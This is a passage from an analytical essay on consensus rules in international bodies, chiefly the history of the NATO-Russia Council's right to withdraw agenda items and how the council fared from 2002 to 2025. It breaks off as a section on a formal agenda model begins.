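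Developing countries have blocked more since the WTO began. At a conference in Cancún in 2003, many of them refused to open negotiations on investment, competition policy and government purchasing, and the members dropped all three subjects from the Doha Round the next year. The WTO has produced fewer agreements, as Steinberg predicted in 2002 that it would if economic power spread and developing countries cooperated. He also expected those agreements to be fairer.

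In February 2024 India stopped the WTO from adding an agreement to make foreign investment easier to its rulebook, although the agreement would have bound only the 126 members that wanted it. India objects to new subjects until the WTO deals with older demands from developing countries. Van den Bossche reports that the supporters tried again at six meetings over the following year and failed each time, with South Africa and Türkiye also objecting. About 90 of the 126 supporters were themselves developing countries, so a veto that protects one weaker state can block what many others want.

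The size of the objector still matters. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) observes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. A small, aid-dependent country probably could not have refused 86 times to let the WTO appoint judges, as the United States did. The paper also argues that consensus favours the status quo, which helps whichever side is happier with it. That side was the developing countries in 1979 and has often been the United States in recent years.

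Many weaker states evidently believe that the consensus rule protects them. In 2024 Singapore and eight other WTO members proposed "responsible consensus", under which countries would promise to consider the organisation's interests as well as their own. The African group and its Caribbean and Pacific allies replied that consensus was non-negotiable and opposed qualifying it. China suggested that a blocking member should at least give clear reasons and keep talking to the others. The United States supported more tolerance on procedural questions but kept blocking the appointment of judges.

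The possibility of a vote might make objectors more willing to compromise. The WTO's rules allow a vote when consensus fails, as do those of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025. But WTO members have voted only a handful of times, once to admit Ecuador, so objectors there may have little reason to fear being outvoted. The NATO-Russia Council instead dealt with deadlock by letting one side withdraw an item.

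### What the statistics measure

Larger studies can show whether these cases are typical, but the best data on voting rules offer little evidence about consensus. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) classifies the rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations as unanimity, majority voting or weighted voting. According to Forethought's summary of the results, small organisations and those dealing with security are more likely to require unanimity, and the founding members' level of democracy made no significant difference.

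Consensus is not one of these categories, and an organisation's practice can differ greatly from its written rule. The WTO's rules provide for majority votes, but members almost never hold them. The executive board of the International Monetary Fund has weighted votes but tries to decide by consensus, and some commentators think it adopted this practice because formal voting had shut out its weaker members. The data are therefore good evidence of what founding governments were willing to sign, but they can't show how often a small state gets its way when decisions are made without a formal vote.

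A survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) gives more direct evidence on the effects of consensus. It asked people who work at international organisations how well those organisations perform. According to Forethought's summary, respondents rated problem-solving lower where the rules required consensus, and higher where diplomats debated the merits of proposals and staff had more independence. Respondents also saw organisations with more debate as more legitimate. The summary doesn't list consensus as a feature associated with higher legitimacy, which counts slightly against the common claim that consensus makes decisions more legitimate. Steinberg, however, thought consensus added legitimacy mainly in the eyes of the public at home, who don't see the bargaining.

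The survey measured opinions, and people inside an organisation may remember one dramatic deadlock better than the many drafts that passed without objection. Organisations with the most divided members may also choose consensus because those members would not join under any other rule. If so, respondents may partly be blaming consensus for disagreements that would exist under any rule.

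## Taking an item off the agenda: the NATO-Russia Council rule

NATO and Russia set up the Permanent Joint Council in 1997 and the NATO-Russia Council in 2002. Russia had a seat in the first, but the NATO members settled their position before meeting with it. In the second, Russia could withhold consensus, as could each NATO member. The members feared that Russia would use this power to paralyse them, so they kept a right to withdraw a matter from the council and decide it without Russia. Russia was the weaker party in both councils because NATO could act in Europe without it and tolerate the consequences.

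### The Permanent Joint Council

NATO proposed closer ties with Russia in the 1990s partly to soften Russian anger at its plans to admit former Soviet allies. According to NATO (1997), its secretary general, Javier Solana, and the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, negotiated for four months. The resulting *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (NATO, 1997) created the Permanent Joint Council. According to *Formal NATO-Russia Relations*, a guide by the research centre BITS, the act is not a treaty and does not legally bind either side.

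Under the act, the council could consult on a long list of security topics and develop initiatives on which the two sides would speak or act in parallel. It could also make joint decisions by consensus, but the two sides promised these only "to the maximum extent possible, where appropriate". The consultations excluded the internal matters of NATO, its members and Russia. Neither side could veto the other's actions, and both stayed free to decide and act independently.

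Three people chaired the council together: NATO's secretary general, a representative of one NATO member in rotation, and a Russian representative. The two sides also had to set the agenda jointly. On paper, this gave Russia a good deal of control over the agenda, much more than Norway has in Brussels or the Inuit Circumpolar Council has on the Arctic Council.

This control was worth little because NATO's members agreed on their positions before the meetings. The act treated NATO and its members as one party and Russia as the other. George Robertson, Solana's successor, later explained that having to coordinate every position in advance made the meetings "prescripted exchanges of views" (NATO, *Statement by the Secretary General at the Joint Point de Presse*). A Russian argument could succeed only if every NATO government was willing to reopen a compromise it had just made with the others.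 Norway has a similar problem when it comments on a text that 27 EU governments are trying to settle.

Lunn reports that Russian officials complained that the council was "a discussion club". Robertson thought it deserved a better reputation. In a speech that NATO published when the council closed in May 2002, he said that it had worked on all nineteen topics in the Founding Act. But its particular successes, on the Balkans and terrorism, were recent and came when Russia and NATO wanted similar things anyway.

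In 1999, NATO decided to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Founding Act made the council the main place for consultation in a crisis, and Russia objected strongly, but NATO went ahead, as the act allowed. Russia then suspended its participation, and regular contacts resumed only in February 2000, almost a year later. Russia had neither changed nor delayed the decision, and the Los Angeles Times' *Russia's Voice in NATO Discussed* reported that Russia had lost confidence in the council.

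### From a possible veto to a safeguard

Russia had more bargaining power after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it gave the American-led coalition intelligence, the use of air corridors and diplomatic help in Central Asia. Anatoly Utkin, a foreign policy expert in Moscow, told the Los Angeles Times that America could do everything it was doing in Afghanistan without its NATO allies but not without Russia.

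In November the British prime minister, Tony Blair, sent a letter to President Vladimir Putin, Robertson and the leaders of all the NATO countries. According to *Russia-NATO Talks* (Abbas 2001), Blair proposed a new council in which Russia and the nineteen allies would meet as equals and decide by consensus on a few subjects, such as terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and peacekeeping. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's decision-making body, would still meet every week without Russia, and NATO would keep the right to make other decisions without consulting Moscow.

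If twenty equals decide by consensus, each can block a decision. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, openly wanted this power, and the broadcaster RFE/RL (2001) quoted him as asking for "the right to vote, if you will, the right to make decisions". On 22 November, reporters in Moscow asked Robertson whether the plan would in effect give Russia a veto in NATO. The Taipei Times reported that he answered "That's one of the implications" and added that it would depend on the subject and that NATO was still exploring the idea.

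A day later, Robertson said Putin did not want a veto over what NATO did. The two remarks are compatible if the first was about blocking the new council and the second about blocking NATO itself. But Robertson didn't draw this distinction in public, and governments in the former Soviet bloc were already worried that Russia would obstruct the alliance.

NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 6 December, and observers expected them to push ahead with Blair's plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *Proposed Russia-NATO Council Under Fire* cites a Reuters report that the United States had second thoughts at the last moment. Western diplomats told Reuters that Washington had begun to listen more to the three former Warsaw Pact countries that had joined NATO in 1999, and to conservative commentators at home. These critics warned that even a narrow formal role would let Russia play the allies off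 against one another. They objected to giving Russia a voice as well as to a possible veto, because Russia could exploit disagreements among the nineteen allies even without a veto.

The ministers agreed to create a new forum but left its details for later. RFE/RL (2001) reported that some of them wanted to test Russia's commitment before involving it in any of NATO's decisions. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, said Russia would have no veto. The ministers' communiqué reserved NATO's right to "independent decision and action at 19 on all issues" consistent with its obligations.

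The next day they met Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, and all twenty governments agreed to work towards a council for "joint action at 20". At the press conference afterwards, a reporter from *Le Monde* asked what Russia would gain if the nineteen could still decide alone whenever they disagreed with Russia (NATO, 2001). Ivanov called this perhaps the most complex part of the day's discussions. He answered that all twenty would at least try to reach joint decisions and would carry them out together. Robertson said that the difference between nineteen plus one and twenty was "more in chemistry than it is in arithmetic".

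Neither man named anything that Russia could insist on if the chemistry failed. By late February, NATO was more specific about what it was offering. *Moscow 'will not get NATO veto'* (Ames, 2002) reports that a NATO spokesman, Yves Brodeur, gave the example of a peacekeeping operation like the one NATO was then running in Macedonia. Russia could attend the meetings that planned and ran the mission if it chose to take part, but it would have no new power to stop NATO from going in alone if it objected.

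Two days later, RFE/RL (2002) reported that negotiators were discussing a safeguard against stalemate that would let the nineteen allies remove an item from the new council's agenda if consensus proved too difficult. The United States, Germany and France had apparently asked for this because they worried about giving Russia too much say. Officials later told Lunn that all three were enthusiastic about working with Russia, so they may have wanted the safeguard because it made a seat for Russia easier to accept.

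The negotiations nearly missed their deadline. On 6 May, three weeks before the planned summit, NATO's negotiator, Günther Altenburg, left Moscow without a deal. *Russia-NATO talks fail to break "council of 20" stalemate* (2002), an Agence France-Presse report in The Baltic Times, cites Russian sources who wanted NATO to give up its "bloc approach", in which the allies agreed their positions before they met Russia. The sources also wanted to settle the future of the old council, but they did not list the removal right among their complaints. This makes some sense, because prior coordination could affect every item on the agenda, while removal would affect only those on which consensus had failed.

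The allies also disagreed about whether the new council should replace the old one or exist beside it. According to officials who spoke to Lunn, Robertson ended this argument by reciting Monty Python's entire dead parrot sketch, with the Permanent Joint Council as the parrot. The old council held its last meeting in Reykjavik on 14 May, and the leaders of all twenty countries launched its successor near Rome on 28 May.

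### How the rule worked

The statements of NATO governments and the press reports of 2002 together describe a procedure with four steps.

1. The allies choose the subjects. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002), they decide among themselves which issues to take to the council and how far to adopt a common position on them. Russia must agree too before an item goes on the agenda.
2. All twenty members discuss the item and look for consensus. NATO's secretary general is in the chair, and any member can prevent a joint decision by objecting.
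3. If they can't reach consensus, the allies can withdraw the item and take it to the North Atlantic Council.
4. The nineteen allies decide there without Russia, again by consensus.

The first step limited Russia's influence before any discussion began. Geoffrey Hoon, the British defence secretary, told parliament in March 2002 that the new council could not come into conflict with the North Atlantic Council, because the North Atlantic Council would have to agree to any area of deeper consultation with Russia (Hansard 2002). Russia could propose a subject, but neither side could make the other discuss it, and the allies could always discuss it without Russia.

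If the fishing cooperative objected to spring dredging under a rule like this, the harbour board would adopt no dates. The port company and the ferry line could then withdraw the item, meet by themselves and send the dredger in April. But they could not present the April date as the board's decision or count on the cooperative to move its moorings.

The value of Russia's consent depended on what NATO needed from Russia. The North Atlantic Council could send NATO troops on a peacekeeping mission, but not Russian ones. If NATO needed Russian soldiers, airspace or intelligence, taking the item off the NATO-Russia Council's agenda would not provide them, so Russia could bargain over the terms. If NATO needed nothing from Russia, a Russian objection could only prevent a joint decision. The allies might still make concessions to get one, but only if they preferred that to acting alone.

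The fourth step gave Russia another way to influence NATO. Taking an item off the council's agenda kept Russia from blocking NATO action, but a single ally that shared Russia's view could still block it. Russia's best hope of preventing a decision was therefore to persuade one of the nineteen allies, and the council gave it at least one meeting a month with all their ambassadors in which to try. The American critics who feared that Russia would play the allies off against one another had recognized this risk.

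NATO could act alone even without the right to remove an item. The White House said the allies kept the freedom to act by consensus "on any issue at any time", which presumably included an issue the twenty were still discussing. But formally withdrawing an item would end the joint discussion, so Russia could no longer argue that NATO should wait for the result. The reports of the rule mention no minimum period of discussion before a withdrawal and no duty to give Russia reasons.

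### What the documents contain

The twenty leaders signed a short text in Rome, usually called the Rome Declaration, which NATO has published in full. Under the declaration, the council operates "on the principle of consensus", and its members take joint decisions and bear equal responsibility for carrying them out. Any member can ask for an extraordinary meeting. The declaration has no clause on removing an item from the agenda.

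Russia had mainly wanted the members to act "in their national capacities" and not as a bloc, and the declaration includes that phrase. Alexander Grushko, later Russia's ambassador to NATO, recalled that the phrase stayed in brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on, until the very last minute. But the same sentence requires members to act consistently with their collective commitments. The allies had commitments to one another that Russia did not share, so the sentence allowed the nineteen to keep coordinating on matters that concerned their alliance.

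The decision sheet of the Rome summit, also published by NATO (2002), doesn't mention removal either. It provides only that the members will implement the declaration "in accordance with their procedures". The White House fact sheet covers the allies' control over subjects and their freedom to act, but doesn't mention withdrawing an item that the council has begun to discuss.

Journalists and analysts describe the removal right in their accounts. Donovan (2002), who reported from Rome for RFE/RL, cites an article by Blair on the front page of that morning's *Corriere della Sera*, an Italian newspaper, which said that Russia would have no veto in the new forum. Donovan then adds that if the full NATO members disagreed with Russia on an issue, they could remove it from the agenda and debate it among themselves. It isn't clear whether this also comes from Blair. The Agence France-Presse report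 from early May gives the same account and says the item would go to the North Atlantic Council.

The right to take an item off the agenda may be written into the council's rules of procedure. Robertson announced on 14 May that the foreign ministers had agreed on such rules, along with the council's principles and work programme. The right could also have been an understanding among the allies that Russia never signed. This is hard to settle because the council releases information only if all its members agree, according to a University of Oslo thesis. An understanding without Russia's signature would have been weaker as a rule but nearly as effective, since Russia could not make the allies continue a discussion.

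### One ally or all nineteen

The accounts also differ on who could remove an item. RFE/RL said in February that "the 19 full members" could, Agence France-Presse said in May that NATO could, and Donovan referred to "full NATO members". All three phrases suggest a collective decision, but a reporter might have used any of them for a right that each ally held separately.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, gave a more specific account soon after the summit. It reported that NATO had introduced "safeguards" that let any member country "retrieve" an issue from the twenty and put it on NATO's own agenda for the nineteen to decide. This is plausible given what other sources report. According to Donovan, the allies kept a veto over subjects if they felt that sharing information with Russia would harm their interests. According to BITS, each ally could also veto a discussion,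 because the agenda needed consensus. An ally that could keep a subject off the agenda might expect to be able to remove it later. But refusing to start a discussion is not quite the same as ending one, and no official text confirms the Jamestown Foundation's account.

The rule for taking an item off the agenda mattered most for Russia's chance of a hearing. If any one ally could withdraw an item, the ally most suspicious of Russia could end the discussion. If all nineteen allies had to agree to withdraw it, one sympathetic ally could keep the discussion going. NATO's power to act was the same in both cases, because any ally could still block a decision once the item reached the North Atlantic Council.

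### Why it was not consensus minus one

In February 2002, RFE/RL compared the safeguard to the OSCE's "consensus minus one" rule. Both let the other members bypass one state's objection, but in different ways.

Under consensus minus one, the joint body still makes the decision and disregards only the objection of the offending state, which could in principle be any member. Under the removal rule, the allies instead took the matter to another body, where Russia had no seat, and the joint body made no decision. They could do this even if Russia had done nothing wrong and merely disagreed about an exercise or a peacekeeping mission. The rule worked only for the allies, because the other body belonged to NATO. Russia could leave the talks and act alone, but it could not move an item to a meeting that excluded the United States and expect NATO to follow the outcome.

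The accounts of the removal rule also mention no restriction to political steps like the OSCE's, and NATO could do whatever its members agreed on and international law allowed. But a decision by the nineteen allies was NATO's alone, so they could not claim to speak for a council that included Russia. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used a closer equivalent of the removal rule when they took their text from a deadlocked conference to the UN General Assembly, although the objectors could attend and vote there.

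### What observers expected in 2002

RFE/RL asked three analysts about the plans in February 2002, when negotiators were still discussing the safeguard. Aleksandr Goltz, a defence analyst in Moscow, welcomed the plans but thought Russian officials would see little difference from the existing council. In his view, Russia and NATO could agree without any council when they already shared a view, as they had after 11 September. He said Russia needed a part in decisions on controversial matters, "something like war in Yugoslavia". The removal rule let the allies exclude Russia from those decisions. Goltz nevertheless expected Putin to accept the offer as a step towards integration with the West.

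Daniel Keohane of the Centre for European Reform in London was more hopeful. He called the plan in some ways a "beefed-up version" of the old council, but expected it to involve Russia much more substantively in subjects where the two sides already shared an interest, such as counterterrorism, military reform and the transfer of missile technology. Keohane and Goltz therefore disagreed less about how the rule would work than about the value of having a say in the easier cases.

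Andrew Weiss, a former adviser on Russia at the US National Security Council, said "absolutely not" when asked whether a larger role for Russia would weaken NATO. He thought the critics failed to recognise how important Russia would be to European security, which was a judgement about Russia rather than about the safeguard. The removal rule did support part of his answer, since Russia could not use an objection in the council to stop the allies from defending one another.

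Some Russian commentators were harsher when the council began. *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, a Moscow daily, wrote that Russia's relations with NATO looked like "a sham" even in the twenty-member format. American officials were also cautious. According to the Arms Control Association, Alexander Vershbow, the US ambassador to Russia, had said in March that Russia needed to overcome a legacy of mistrust and that NATO needed to be more flexible in considering Russian views.

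The Jamestown Foundation, which made the most specific prediction about removal, noted that the safeguard was still untested and expected the Russians to turn any use of it "into scenes". If so, withdrawing an item would hurt the allies politically each time, and they might prefer to keep a difficult subject off the agenda from the start. That would avoid the quarrel but also deny Russia a hearing on the subjects that Goltz thought mattered most. From Rome, Donovan cited analysts who already saw an American-led attack on Iraq as a possible test.

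## What the NATO-Russia Council did, 2002 to 2025

The war in Iraq damaged the NATO-Russia Council, though not in the way analysts in Rome had expected. Paul Fritch, who headed the Russia section of NATO's international staff, recalled that the allies quarrelled so much with one another over the war that they had little energy left for new work with Russia.

Fritch's recollections appear in the 2013 study by Lunn, a former secretary general of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. Lunn met officials from national delegations and NATO's staff between May 2012 and July 2013, and quotes most of them without names. They are good sources on what the council discussed and how NATO understood its failures, but weaker on Russia's reasons, because Lunn takes Russian views mostly from published interviews and what NATO officials remembered. But the officials spoke before Russia annexed Crimea, so the annexation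 could not have influenced how they described the earlier meetings.

### Where joint work succeeded

The council's ambassadors sat in alphabetical order, so Russia did not face a row of allies. Working groups did most of the practical work and chose their own agendas.

Officials told Lunn that the counter-terrorism group was among the most successful. Its members compared lessons from recent attacks and developed equipment to detect explosives from a distance in places such as metro stations. Russian ships also joined NATO's counter-terrorist patrols in the Mediterranean. According to NATO's *NRC Practical Cooperation* (2010), joint training began in December 2004 and the ships deployed in 2006 and 2007. Fritch notes that Russia was the first country outside NATO to contribute to an operation under the alliance's mutual defence clause.

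The Afghan army needed Russian helicopters, spare parts, pilots and mechanics. The council set up a group to arrange this, and NATO created a trust fund to support it. *Как создавался и работал Совет Россия—НАТО*, a chronology of the council in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, dates the fund to 2011. Another programme trained Afghan and Central Asian officers to fight the drug trade.

The council also had some success in preparing for accidents. From 2004 to 2007, its four nuclear powers took turns showing the others how they would respond to an accident with a nuclear weapon. After the loss of the Russian submarine *Kursk*, Russia and NATO signed an agreement on rescuing submarine crews, and Russia took part in three NATO-led rescue exercises.

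In all these cases both sides wanted much the same thing, Russia usually had something NATO could use, and no country had to change its defence policy. Russia met resistance when it asked for more. For example, it wanted to attend the meetings of the fifty or so countries contributing to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, but some allies objected that this would give it privileged access to NATO's decisions. Because Russia had no troops in the force, secrecy rules also severely limited what the allies could tell it.

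### Where it did not

Missile defence overshadowed the council's other work. Russia saw US plans to base missile facilities in Europe as a threat. In March 2007 the allies' ambassadors scheduled two meetings on the plans for the same day in April, first among themselves and then with Russia, according to *RFG on Missile Defense* (2007), a leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO. A week after those meetings, at a council session in Oslo, NATO reported that all 26 allies believed the plans could not upset the strategic balance, while Russia had "fundamental concerns".

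Six years later, the council's working group on missile defence had held a computer exercise and was considering joint centres for sharing data, but it hadn't got beyond general principles. Russia asked to observe all of NATO's own discussions on the subject. The allies refused because they considered missile defence NATO's internal business.

The council did no better on conventional arms. On the day of the Oslo session, President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In July 2013 a Russian deputy defence minister told the council that the treaty was dead. But the council was never the main place for negotiating arms control. States discussed conventional forces at the OSCE in Vienna, and neither the United States nor Russia wanted the whole council discussing their bilateral nuclear talks. Russian officials sometimes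 said they preferred to discuss nuclear weapons only with the other nuclear powers. Although Russia was the weaker party in the council, it had better places to bargain elsewhere than most of the allies did.

NATO wanted more military transparency, mainly information about forces and exercises, than Russia would give. One official told Lunn that offering Russia arms control proposals was "like playing tennis with someone who refuses to hit the ball back". In December 2009 the US Mission to NATO (2009) reported that Russia had used a meeting about two of its exercises to criticise NATO harshly. But in July 2013 Russia gave a detailed briefing on its next big exercise, Zapad 2013, and NATO officials took this as a sign that Russia might be more willing to cooperate.

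### Cyber security and the German paper

Russia tried more than once to put cyber security on the council's agenda. At a meeting in October 2009, its ambassador, Dmitry Rogozin, proposed a long list of new subjects, including cyber security, energy security, climate change and the Arctic. According to *NATO-Russia* (2009), a cable from the US Mission to NATO, the allies' ambassadors warned against taking on the list. They wanted a few quick practical results, and the Americans suspected that Moscow had not approved most of Rogozin's ideas.

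That suspicion is harder to apply to the next attempt, because it came from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. In April 2013 he praised the council's work on terrorism, piracy and rescue at sea, and suggested adding cyber security. The council did not agree. Lunn explains in a footnote that the allies had not yet decided on a common position.

This was a strange reason in a council whose members were supposed to speak for their own countries. If the allies had no common position, Russia might have influenced what some of them thought, as it had hoped to do in 2002. The allies may have had good grounds for caution about sharing their cyber defences with Russia, but the reason Lunn records would apply to any new subject on which they had not yet agreed.

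Germany, by contrast, put forward a proposal on transparency without waiting for the other allies. Its paper on a "Common Space of Trust" was meant as a concrete offer to revive transparency, with measures such as giving notice of planned exercises and discussing them. Germany, which had high hopes at first, introduced the paper in the council's working group on defence and also discussed it at length with Russia alone.

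Russia rejected the proposal, even though the version under discussion covered only past exercises and NATO countries would have offered information without requiring any in return. Officials gave Lunn several possible explanations. Officially, Russia said such talks could begin only when they took all military factors into account. Russia may also have seen little to gain, because Western armed forces were already fairly open, and it may not have wanted anyone watching while it reorganised its own forces.

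Several allies disliked the paper too. They objected to its lack of reciprocity and to the way Germany had negotiated it, and worried that it would complicate the arms control talks in Vienna. NATO officials concluded that an initiative worked out bilaterally was hard to pursue, which made other allies less likely to try one. But Russia refused even though Germany had stopped acting as part of the bloc, which counts against the idea that Russia would have cooperated if the other allies had done the same.

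### The right that nobody seems to have used

There is no documented case of the allies removing an item from the council's agenda to decide it among themselves. Lunn's study records none, and neither does *How to challenge an international order* (Schmitt 2020), which draws on 39 interviews about the council with diplomats and NATO staff between 2015 and 2018, and on one meeting that Schmitt attended. The council kept its proceedings confidential, so a quiet withdrawal could have gone unnoticed, but the Russian government would probably have complained in public if it had lost an important item this way.

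The allies may never have needed the right, because the council seldom came close to a decision that Russia could block. Officials admitted to Lunn that the council had not produced the joint decisions expected of an equal partnership. Members mostly repeated known positions in its political discussions, which one official called "declaratory rather than consultative".

The allies' right to withdraw an item could have had an effect even if they never used it, because Russia might have compromised earlier if it had expected them to withdraw items whenever it stalled. But this could only work on subjects that the allies could decide alone and were willing to bring to the council, and they usually kept subjects they could decide alone out of it.

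Every agenda item needed the consent of every member, so NATO members could keep a subject from being discussed. In November 2003, protests in Georgia known as the Rose Revolution forced out President Eduard Shevardnadze. Igor Ivanov, then Russia's foreign minister, had personally mediated the departure and offered to brief the other ministers at the council's meeting a few days later. Fritch calls Georgia obviously the most urgent security issue of the day, but NATO refused to put it on the agenda, so the Russians could not brief the council on a subject they knew more about than anyone else in the room.

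*NATO-Russia dialogue and the future of the NATO-Russia Council*, a 2016 paper by Kadri Liik and Merle Maigre for the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes a general pattern. To give Russia a real discussion, the allies were not supposed to agree on positions in advance for subjects that the whole council would discuss freely. Allies that felt exposed on a subject therefore vetoed discussing it, and many sensitive issues never reached the council.

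Russia used the same power, repeatedly rejecting attempts to discuss its short-range nuclear weapons. This protected its own freedom of action but gave it no influence over what NATO did. The allies, by contrast, could keep a NATO decision away from the council and still take it in the North Atlantic Council.

When the allies did agree to discuss a sensitive subject, they often coordinated first. Officials said that some subjects were open to free discussion, while on others the 28 allies would speak with one voice. Nobody had formally defined which subjects were NATO's internal business. Some officials said that they tried hard to keep discussions free, and that Russia knew from its bilateral contacts how much the allies disagreed. Another pointed out that "no one can prevent a phone call". Lavrov once remarked at a ministers' meeting that he felt more like a guest than a member of a council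 of equals. Lunn concluded that the council still had the same problem as its predecessor.

Together, the agenda veto and prior coordination did most of what item removal was designed to do, but earlier and with less fuss. This was probably worse for Russia than removal, because a removed item would at least have been discussed first.

One exception came in late 2004, when mass protests over a rigged election in Ukraine, the Orange Revolution, threatened to cause a crisis. The council's foreign ministers agreed on a joint statement that Fritch found surprisingly forceful. Fritch thought the relationship was closest to normal over the next two years, while Liik and Maigre say a lasting downturn began with the revolution. Both may be right, because Fritch was looking at the working groups, which were busy, and Liik and Maigre were looking at the wider political relationship.

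### The breaks and the end

The allies could also stop a discussion more bluntly, by no longer holding meetings. After Russia's war with Georgia began in August 2008, the German broadcaster DW reported that the foreign ministers of the 26 allies had agreed on 19 August to hold no more sessions until Russian troops left Georgia.

By October most allies wanted to talk again. The United States, Canada and a handful of small Central European allies were still blocking meetings of ambassadors, according to *RFG* (2008), a cable in which the US Mission to NATO asked Washington for guidance. The mission expected this position to become unsustainable and suggested informal meetings outside the council. The allies would coordinate beforehand and face Russia as "26+1", essentially the format of the old Permanent Joint Council. The mission predicted that Russia might refuse, but argued that Russia would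 then be the one turning down dialogue.

At a meeting in Corfu, Greece, in June 2009, the council's foreign ministers agreed to resume military cooperation and high-level political consultations. Russian troops were still in Georgia's breakaway regions, so the suspension ended without Russia fully meeting NATO's condition. Russia had, however, got nothing from the council during the suspension.

Russia could stall the council as well. In November 2009 it abruptly ended six months of joint work on a plan to reform the council, calling the proposals too drastic. The US Mission to NATO (2009) concluded that Moscow wanted to keep the council "a talking shop" that it could use to divide the allies. In response, the mission planned a letter with other allies to delay a joint review of security threats that Russia wanted. Either side could stop a project the other valued without needing a special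 rule.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NATO suspended all practical cooperation but kept the council open for meetings of ambassadors. This left the political discussions, which had always gone worse than the practical work. The council met in June 2014 and then not again until April 2016. Russia had some say in the delay. In early 2016, TASS reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, insisted there would be no meeting without an agenda acceptable to both sides.

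NATO (2024) counts eleven meetings after the annexation of Crimea: three in 2016, three in 2017, two each in 2018 and 2019, and one in January 2022. That count leaves out the June 2014 meeting, which Kommersant includes.

Ukraine was always the first item at the council's meetings. From December 2016, Russia refused to adopt a formal agenda because it did not want to endorse Ukraine as a standing subject. NATO's deputy secretary general, Rose Gottemoeller, found a way round this with the Russian ambassador. The secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, sent Russia a letter of invitation listing the usual three items (Ukraine, Afghanistan and the reduction of military risks), and the Russians kept to them, so the council discussed the same subjects without a formal agenda.

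The meetings changed little else. In January 2019 the council discussed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which the allies accused Russia of violating, and NATO (2019) reported no sign of a breakthrough. *Adapting NATO-Russia dialogue*, a policy brief from NATO's own college (Ozawa, 2021), described the council as in de facto deadlock over Ukraine. Later that year Russia suspended its mission to NATO.

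The council last met on 12 January 2022, when Russian troops were massed near Ukraine. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that NATO rejected Russia's demand for a new security settlement in Europe, and that Russia did not promise to pull back. Russia launched its full-scale invasion the next month. In June the allies declared that they could no longer consider Russia a partner.

On 3 December 2025, after NATO foreign ministers met in Brussels, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, announced that the council no longer existed. According to TASS's *NATO has decided to disband NATO-Russia Council, says Sikorski*, he attributed this to a statement by the secretary general, Mark Rutte, and added that the 1997 Founding Act was no longer in effect either. A Ukrainian report, UNN's *NATO-Russia Council officially ceased to exist*, also reports the announcement.

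NATO does not seem to have confirmed Sikorski's statement. NATO's (2025) summary of the meeting doesn't mention the council, and neither does the Polish government's *Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski takes part in NATO foreign ministers meeting* (2025). Sikorski may have reported a formal decision that NATO chose not to publicise, or may have treated a remark by Rutte as one. The allies had disagreed earlier that year over whether to renounce the Founding Act, and Polish governments had long wanted to, so Sikorski had some reason to present the matter as settled. A formal decision would have made little practical difference, because the council had been inactive for almost four years.

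### Why it achieved so little

One explanation is that the rule gave Russia little real power. Liik and Maigre think Russia hoped to become a decision-maker in NATO with something close to a veto, and the council could never give it that. A Russian objection could stop only joint action, which explains why Russia had so little effect on missile defence. But the rule doesn't explain why the council did well on some subjects and badly on others, because it applied to all of them.

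Russian diplomats preferred to blame the allies for acting as a bloc. One told Schmitt that they would rather deal with individual nations than with "29 against 1". The refusal to discuss cyber security supports this complaint. But Russia gave the allies reasons to stay together. Linas Linkevičius, a former Lithuanian ambassador to NATO, recalled that many allies strongly opposed prior coordination, and that Russia tried to use their differences to split them. Schmitt describes a later attempt, in which a Russian delegate asked the Greek representative how Athens could side with its "tormentors", meaning Germany, which had pressed for austerity in Greece. According to the American mission, such behaviour had already made the allies more united in 2009.

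In *Relations with Russia* (2024), NATO holds Russia solely responsible for the war in Ukraine and for the collapse of the partnership. Kupiecki and Menkiszak (2020), in *Documents Talk*, go further, arguing that Russia had always wanted a share in NATO's decisions and used its contacts to weaken the alliance from within. Kupiecki is a Polish diplomat and NATO co-sponsored the book, so this is one side's case. Schmitt's interviews give it some independent support, at least for the period after 2014. They suggest that Russian diplomats cared more about recognition as a great power than about solving security problems. For example, Russia brought up the risk of aircraft collisions but declined the allies' offer to move the subject to a technical forum.

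Russia's wars explain when cooperation stopped, but they do less to explain why the council was already making little progress on missile defence and conventional arms before August 2008.

The best explanation for the whole record is that the two sides' interests were too far apart. Liik and Maigre compare a compromise between NATO's and Russia's views of European security to one between a square and a circle. The council's members cooperated on helicopters, drugs and submarine rescue, where their interests overlapped, but the council failed where those interests conflicted. Many allies had hoped that years of practical cooperation would soften the conflicts, but it did not.

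This explanation can be too convenient, though, because after any negotiation fails, the parties' interests look incompatible. The council never took up cyber security, so nobody found out whether its members' interests were compatible on that subject. A more open agenda might have turned up a few more subjects on which Russia and some of the allies could agree, though it probably would not have settled missile defence or prevented a war.

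Several proposals for a successor would give it a smaller role. Liik and Maigre wanted the council to concentrate on preventing accidental clashes. *Recalibrating Relations with Russia* (2025), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, mentions a modest forum for managing crises as an alternative to dropping the Founding Act. The American envoy Jared Kushner apparently has a larger role in mind. Fakti.bg's *Kushner Sees NATO–Russia Council as a Model for Europe*, which relays a *Washington Post* column, reports that in November 2026 he was considering the old council as a model for talks between Russia and European countries on European security. European officials replied that they would agree to a new security framework only after a ceasefire in Ukraine.

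## How control of the agenda divides influence: a worked model

Russia got little from the NATO-Russia Council, but we can't tell from the council's history how much the allies' right to withdraw items contributed to this, because they seem never to have used it. A simple model can separate the effect of such a rule from the effect of the parties' interests. In the standard version, every possible policy is a point on a line, and each party prefers policies closer to its favourite point. Influence then depends on who can make proposals, who can keep a subject off the agenda, and what happens if nobody agrees.

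### The power to propose

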